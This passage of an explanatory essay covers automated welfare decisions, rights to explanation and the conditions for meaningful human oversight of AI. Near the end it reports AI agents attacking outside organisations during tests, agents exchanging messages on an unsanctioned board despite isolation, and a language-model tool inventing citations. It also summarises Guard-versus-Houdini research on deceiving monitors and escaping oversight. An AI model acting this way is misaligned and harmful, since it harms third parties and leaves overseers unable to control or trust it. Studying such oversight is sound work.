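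Families knew even less, and many could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong, so they did not know which document would correct it. Meanwhile, the authorities stopped their benefits and often demanded a whole year's money back over a small mistake. Nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of the families had low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

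A model of this kind can also seem to confirm its own bias. Suppose 8,000 Dutch and 2,000 foreign parents apply, and one in ten applications from each group contains an error. If officials review 500 applications from each group, they find 50 errors in each. A program that treats every unreviewed application as correct would calculate an error rate of 2.5 per cent for foreign parents and about 0.6 per cent for Dutch ones. The rates would differ fourfold only because officials reviewed 25 per cent of the foreign parents' applications and about 6 per cent of the Dutch parents'.

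Even so, Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a Dutch question-and-answer sheet, describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. The model helped to determine which families officials investigated, but the demands for repayment came from the harsh recovery rules. A parent selected for investigation at random would have faced the same demand.

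### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began designing a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check in 2019. They wanted to investigate fewer people, since more than half of the city's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing. The Pulitzer Center describes the model and its performance, based on several versions of the model and test data that the city released to journalists.

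Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as her assets and whether she had claimed before. It left out nationality, gender and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate contribution to the score from each fact, and sometimes from a pair of facts, then adds them up. People can read these contributions, unlike the weights of a neural network.

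The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged people from different groups at similar rates. The first version failed this test in 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, although nationality was not among its inputs. The designers had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and any bias in those investigations could have carried over to the model.

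The engineers corrected Smart Check by changing how much each past case counted. In an invented example, 60 of 100 investigations of non-Western applicants had found errors, compared with 40 of 100 investigations of Western applicants. Engineers could count each of the 60 as five sixths of a case and each of the 40 as one and a quarter, so that both groups would seem to have 50 errors. They would adjust the cases without errors in the opposite direction. After a correction of this kind, Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

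In the national register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam stated that its Smart Check model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. The city then tested the model in 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications that caseworkers also reviewed. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did, and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. Chance may have played a part with so few cases, but the designers had balanced the model using past investigations, and the new applicants may have differed from the people in those.

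The city stopped the pilot that November after spending about €500,000. It went back to its caseworkers, whom its own tests had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, objected that going back to the caseworkers was a decision too. He has a point, since the promised report on their biases has been postponed several times.

A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed Smart Check from the start. Its members persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but still thought it disproportionate to score everyone when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, asked why nobody was building a program to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Testing the model for bias cannot settle that question, because it concerns the model's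 purpose. Elsewhere in the country, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in May 2026 because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### Explanations that people can use

Lazar thinks that governments owe explanations mainly to the community as a whole. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation*, argues that governments owe them to each person, because people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy". This includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes.

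One of her examples is Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him after a personality test. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants do not have a lawyer in the family, and if they were told only that they had scored red, they would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it had anything to do with the job.

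Vredenburgh argues that to challenge a decision, people need to know the rule and the reasons for having it, and that to plan ahead, they need to know what generally leads to the result they want. She does not ask for every step of the computation. Since most people lack the time and training to use this information, she would also give them free help from experts, much as caseworkers once explained welfare rules. Where a system imposes serious harms or decides entitlements, she would forbid methods so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply.

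*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. A more practical objection is that an explanation alone changes nothing. Vredenburgh uses Robodebt to show that people could correct mistakes once campaigners had publicised the averaging method. But the student in the example would still have needed proof of when she worked, and an official obliged to look at it.

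In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh concedes that people cannot overturn a decision without a way to appeal, but adds that an appeals process is useless to those who don't know whether they have grounds. Robodebt suggests that a successful appeal must also change the rule if it is to protect anyone else. People who appealed and won had their own debts cancelled, while the department went on charging others by the same method.

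The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would help with this. It called for a clear way to seek review, a plain-language explanation of any automated process, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms behind that process. It also called for a body to audit automated decisions and for the publication of tribunal rulings that involve important points of law. According to Services Australia, which now runs welfare payments, the government has accepted the recommendations, some only in principle.

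In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney concludes that such reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of the harm. He had seen the problem firsthand as a member of the tribunal, and a later member cited his criticism of averaging when ruling against the department in 2018.

### What European and Californian law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, keeps the 1995 directive's right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person reach a human being, give their side and contest the result.

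The word "solely" in Article 22 left a gap, which the EU's Court of Justice narrowed in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a lender with a woman's credit score, and the lender turned her down. The agency could say that it had only supplied a number, and the lender could say that it had made the decision itself. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the Dutch tax authorities could not have avoided Article 22 just by having an official open each file if the official relied heavily on a score she could not explain.

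A second dispute concerned what people can learn about how they were judged. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes the controversy over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the court decided that it does, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. People must be able to understand which of their data were used and how. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh the company's interests against the person's.

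That kind of explanation would have suited the Australian student. The single sentence "If your employer had reported this income for January to June, you would have no debt" would have shown her exactly what she had to prove.

California's 2026 law on dismissals decided by AI alone again raises the question of what "solely" means, this time at work. An employer could have a manager approve every dismissal the software proposes, then argue that AI did not decide alone. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

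### Which harms came from the technology

Clerks who averaged the student's income by hand would have produced the same false A$5,525 debt, and the department could have sent her the same unexplained notice. But clerks could not have done this to nearly as many people. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and by late 2016 the system was sending 20,000 notices a week. Automation let a bad rule harm many more people before the appeals system could correct it. The department, however, had warnings by January 2017 and chose to continue for almost three years.

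Clerks in the Netherlands could also have been suspicious of foreigners, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own. But the model combined many facts into one number, so an official could act on a bias without seeing it. A simpler program, or one that listed its reasons, would have exposed the use of nationality, but it would not have made the demands for a year's repayment less harsh. Amsterdam found the bias within months because it chose a readable model and tested its results on real applicants.

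Language models can make up the grounds for a decision, a fault that neither of the older systems had. In 2025 the Australian government published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The review cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from the Federal Court case that had ended Robodebt's averaging. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000. The department said that the corrections did not affect the recommendations.

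Nobody is known to have lost a payment because of those errors. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who knew the field, noticed and reported them. A jobseeker who received a penalty notice citing an invented ruling would have an explanation in plain English but would need a lawyer to discover that it was false.

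## When human oversight is real

Chris Rudge checked Deloitte's review without being asked. Governments and companies usually promise more regular supervision of an AI system by a member of staff, but that person may do little more than click "approve" all day. *Meaningful oversight* means supervision by people who can detect a fault, have the power to stop or correct it, and have reason to use that power.

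### One reviewer and four conditions

Take a welfare officer whose department uses an AI system to recommend when to stop someone's benefits. Each recommendation needs her approval. She handles 80 a day, which gives her six minutes for each if she takes no breaks.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what she would need. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

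| Condition | What it means | How the welfare officer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | The payment stops overnight whatever she clicks |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the case, the system and her options to recognise a risk and avert it | She sees a risk score of 87 but not the missed appointment behind it |
| Self-control | She can decide what to do and carry it through | After four hours of nearly identical cases, she cannot keep her mind on the next one |
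| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent harm | Her bonus depends on how many cases she closes |

Overseers have causal power only if their options work. Halting a whole production line may be costly, but it is a real option. Pressing a broken stop button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

Trying to strengthen one condition can weaken another. If the department makes the officer write a report whenever she rejects a recommendation, she may become more careful. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people may let a doubtful output stand if they fear they couldn't justify overriding it. The department could reduce this temptation by also making her justify a random sample of her approvals.

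A reliable system makes her job harder in another way. After a week in which all 400 recommendations were right, she can reasonably pay less attention to the next one. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called the resulting habit "learned carelessness". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to how employers design the job, and recommends stimulating work that leaves supervisors some autonomy, which would rule out 80 near-identical approvals a day.

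The conditions are also relevant to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a department that denies its officer any of the three cannot fairly blame her for what she approves. People in her position may also feel that they are not to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

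### Control over the whole arrangement

A careful officer cannot do much about a system that ignores the facts that matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, therefore consider everyone who designs, buys and uses a system, along with the machine. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant their two conditions to apply more widely:

- *Tracking*: what the system does changes when the relevant human reasons change, or when the facts that bear on those reasons change.
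- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. It had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most photographs of wolves, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The welfare department could look for similar failures by changing one fact in a file, such as adding a letter showing that the claimant was in surgery on the day she missed her appointment. If the system still recommends stopping her benefits and the officer has no time to read the letter, the arrangement fails the tracking condition.

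Tracing can fail even if everybody is competent and well-meaning. The engineers may know that the system never reads attached letters, but assume that the officer does. The officer may know that she will have to answer for the decision, but assume that the system has read the letters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. One person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its decisions, so the department would have to train the officer in those limits or make an engineer answerable for the decisions.

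By this account, a human need not approve every action. If self-driving cars cope badly with cyclists, planners could keep the two apart by giving the cars their own lanes. But control does not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander may have full control of a weapon and knowingly use it for an unlawful attack. Similarly, Robodebt officials knew about the averaging and the legal doubts, so the scheme needed scrutiny from somebody who did not share the department's aim of recovering money.

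### Why a rule requiring a reviewer can backfire

Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Some rely too much on the algorithm, while others override it when it is right. He also told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

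Green's other, more troubling finding is that an agency may adopt a flawed system it would never let decide alone, once a human has to sign off on each decision. If the system then causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the human. Suppose an agency wrongly stops 300 people's benefits a year, and a new system would wrongly stop 500. A reviewer who catches a tenth of the system's mistakes brings this down to 450. If the promise of a reviewer persuaded the agency to buy the system, the safeguard has led to 150 more wrongful decisions a year.

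Green would shift the main burden from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and evidence and approved them through a democratic process. To test its oversight, the welfare department might give its officers 1,000 old cases, including 50 that the system got wrong, and measure how many of the 50 they catch when reviewing 80 cases a day.

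This would have made the doubts about Robodebt public in advance. But it would be slow, and a government with a large majority might approve a bad system anyway. Some evidence also favors reviewers. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which Maria De-Arteaga and two co-authors studied an American child-protection hotline where a software fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Information from the calls, which the program did not use, probably helped them. The kind of trial Green proposes could identify reviewers who have such an advantage.

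### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has kept the human reviewer but specified more of what she needs. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many that decide on welfare, credit or jobs. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and so prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as the circumstances require, the people in charge must be able to:

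- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may trust its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in this list, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions. The Act's penalties give companies a reason to comply, but they do not stop a department from paying its officer by the number of cases she closes. The list also omits understanding the system's inputs. An officer could interpret a recommendation perfectly and still miss that somebody had typed in the wrong date.

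The item on trusting the output too readily is also a weak requirement. A department might try to meet it with an hour's training, but knowing about automation bias does not give the officer more time per case. The Act does not define "effective", so courts and standards bodies will have to decide how much is enough.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But European or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

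None of this binds anyone yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the day the amendments entered into force. The new dates, which the National Law Review reported in July, are 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and credit decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys.

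### How many people it would take

The welfare officer at least sees every case. Suppose instead that a company runs 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and that each takes one consequential action an hour, such as sending money or changing a customer's records. If checking an action takes three minutes, one person can check 20 an hour, so reviewing every action would take 1,500 people working at all times. Since a week has 168 hours and most employees work about 40, the company would need about 6,300 reviewers.

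It could check a random sample instead. If it checks a share $s$ of all actions, the chance of catching a fault that occurs $n$ times is $1-(1-s)^n$. For a 1 per cent sample and a fault that occurs 100 times, this is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

| Share of actions checked | People at work at all times | Chance of catching a fault that occurs once | Chance of catching a fault that occurs 100 times |
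|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 150 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15 | 1% | 63% |

These figures assume that the company chooses which actions to check at random and that a checker recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only 40 per cent of them, like the reviewer in the earlier override example, the chances in the bottom row fall to 0.4 per cent and 33 per cent.

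Sampling suits faults that recur and that the company can undo. Even with a perfect checker, a 1 per cent sample catches a recurring fault only after it has happened 100 times on average. Such a sample offers almost no protection against a single transfer that empties an account.

The company could therefore insist on approving the most dangerous actions in advance. If one action in 200 is irreversible, 150 an hour would need approval. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would keep 50 people busy. But a rule or another AI system would have to pick out the 150, and it might overlook the most dangerous one.

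### How late developers noticed in 2026

Two AI companies found out in 2026 that their own agents had done things nobody had authorised. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test.

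METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. One person spending ten seconds on each would have needed almost five working weeks to read them all.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. The company may have known about the breaches for some time before disclosing them, so the interval between April and 30 July does not measure how long it took to notice them.

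OpenAI had causal power over its agents and moved to contain them once it knew what they had done, but it lacked epistemic access until a week after the attack had ended. It was like Wiener's patient, whose muscles work but whose brain gets no signal from them. These few cases cannot show how long developers usually take to notice faults, because those caught within minutes rarely make the news. But they show that a company can have skilled staff, a working off switch and good reason to avoid a scandal, and still learn of a fault too late to stop the harm.

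### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

Outsiders might notice such faults before they harm anyone, but they currently see very little. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. It estimates that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals in conflict with human ones. The sample excludes several leading developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange.

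A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, so these figures measure disclosure rather than safety. Still, disclosure can change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers.

An auditor can look beyond what a company chooses to publish, but the four conditions apply to her too. If the company chooses and pays her, she has a reason to report few problems. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report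 falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories went on to pollute less. The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it which change mattered most.

In September 2026, six US technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A signatory could therefore drop an auditor whose findings it disliked.

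Auditors usually visit periodically, so they can miss faults that develop between visits. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to place inside their companies could watch more continuously. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them every few years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. The agency can also order a plant to shut down. An evaluator invited into an AI company may see just as much as these inspectors, but if she can only write a report, she has epistemic access without causal power. Evaluators will provide stronger oversight if they can also alert a regulator and the company cannot dismiss them for doing so.

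### Telling people that they are responsible

Another proposal is to make it clearer who will answer for a mistake. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, report a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed ten written cases. Each doctor gave a first diagnosis, saw the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could then change her mind if the two disagreed. The groups differed only in what the researchers told them about responsibility. Liu and Wu also compared the doctors' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, with how often they were right:

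| What the researchers told the doctors | Final diagnoses that were right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| The doctor and the AI's developers are equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders of responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Making doctors fully responsible did not improve their diagnoses. Sharing responsibility equally made their confidence match their accuracy much less closely. It may also have made them less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. Reminders at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

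This is a large effect from a small trial, with 24 doctors in each group after Liu and Wu excluded nine who failed attention checks. The cases were simulated, and the doctors knew which rule applied to them. In a busy clinic, they might soon click past the reminders. The result also does not show that reminders help doctors catch an AI system's errors. Doctors who got reminders changed their diagnoses more often than those told nothing, so they may have done better by taking good advice, although doctors under equal sharing also changed their diagnoses more often and did no better.

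The full-responsibility result is still a reason to doubt that liability alone will produce careful oversight. The threat of liability doesn't help a doctor who already wants to get the diagnosis right but lacks the time or knowledge to do so.

### AI that supervises AI

An AI system can read 70,000 messages even if people cannot. Suppose a monitor reads all 30,000 actions an hour in the earlier example, and flags 95 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would send people about 300 actions an hour, which the same 15 checkers could review. A harmful action would have a 95 per cent chance of reaching a person, up from 1 per cent. But if one action in 10,000 is harmful, there would be about three real alarms and 300 false ones each hour, so the checkers will learn to expect false alarms.

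The 95 per cent also has to hold when the agents are more capable than the monitor and try to deceive it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping its oversight. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is $d$ points below Houdini's, its chance of winning is

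$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}.$$

Equal players each win half the time, while a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time.

A weak Guard might do better with intermediaries. It would supervise a slightly stronger model, which would then supervise a stronger one, and so on. This makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Here is what the formula gives for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, assuming that ability raises skill in both roles equally:

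| Number of steps | All steps succeed if neither role has an advantage | All steps succeed if the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

So intermediaries help only if catching deception is easier than deceiving, and even then too many of them make things worse. Engineers could try to make deception easier to catch, for example by giving the supervisor complete logs and letting it rerun the other system's work.

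Engels and colleagues estimated success rates for four games at a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one impostor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

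A judge who tossed a coin would get 50 per cent in Debate, so its much better figure is less impressive than it looks. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens. More encouragingly, although stronger models were more likely to produce a hidden fault that worked, they were no better at getting a working one past the Guard.

These are simplified games in which researchers told the models to deceive, so the percentages are not forecasts for real systems. A model that says how it would escape might fail if it tried, and a real attacker might hide faults much better. Still, the results suggest that a company should not leave a far weaker model to supervise its strongest one. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share mistakes, so a monitor of similar strength could miss some of the strongest model's errors. People will also have to check the monitor, partly by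 testing it on faults they have planted, because interpretability cannot yet reveal everything a model is doing.

### Signs that oversight is real

A regulator, journalist or member of staff can look for evidence that supervision works without having to understand the AI system:

- Reviewers override the system about as often as it is wrong. If an independent check finds that 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject only 0.2 per cent, they are catching at most one error in 25.
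- They catch errors that someone has planted. Airports already test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A welfare department could mix known mistakes into its officer's cases and publish the share she finds.
- They spend long enough on each case to have read it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed this account of its process.
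- Somebody has ordered a stop, as OpenAI did when it paused training, and the people who raised the alarm still have their jobs. If a system has had known faults for a year and nobody has ever stopped it, the power to do so may exist only on paper.
- Supervisors find most faults before the people harmed by them do.
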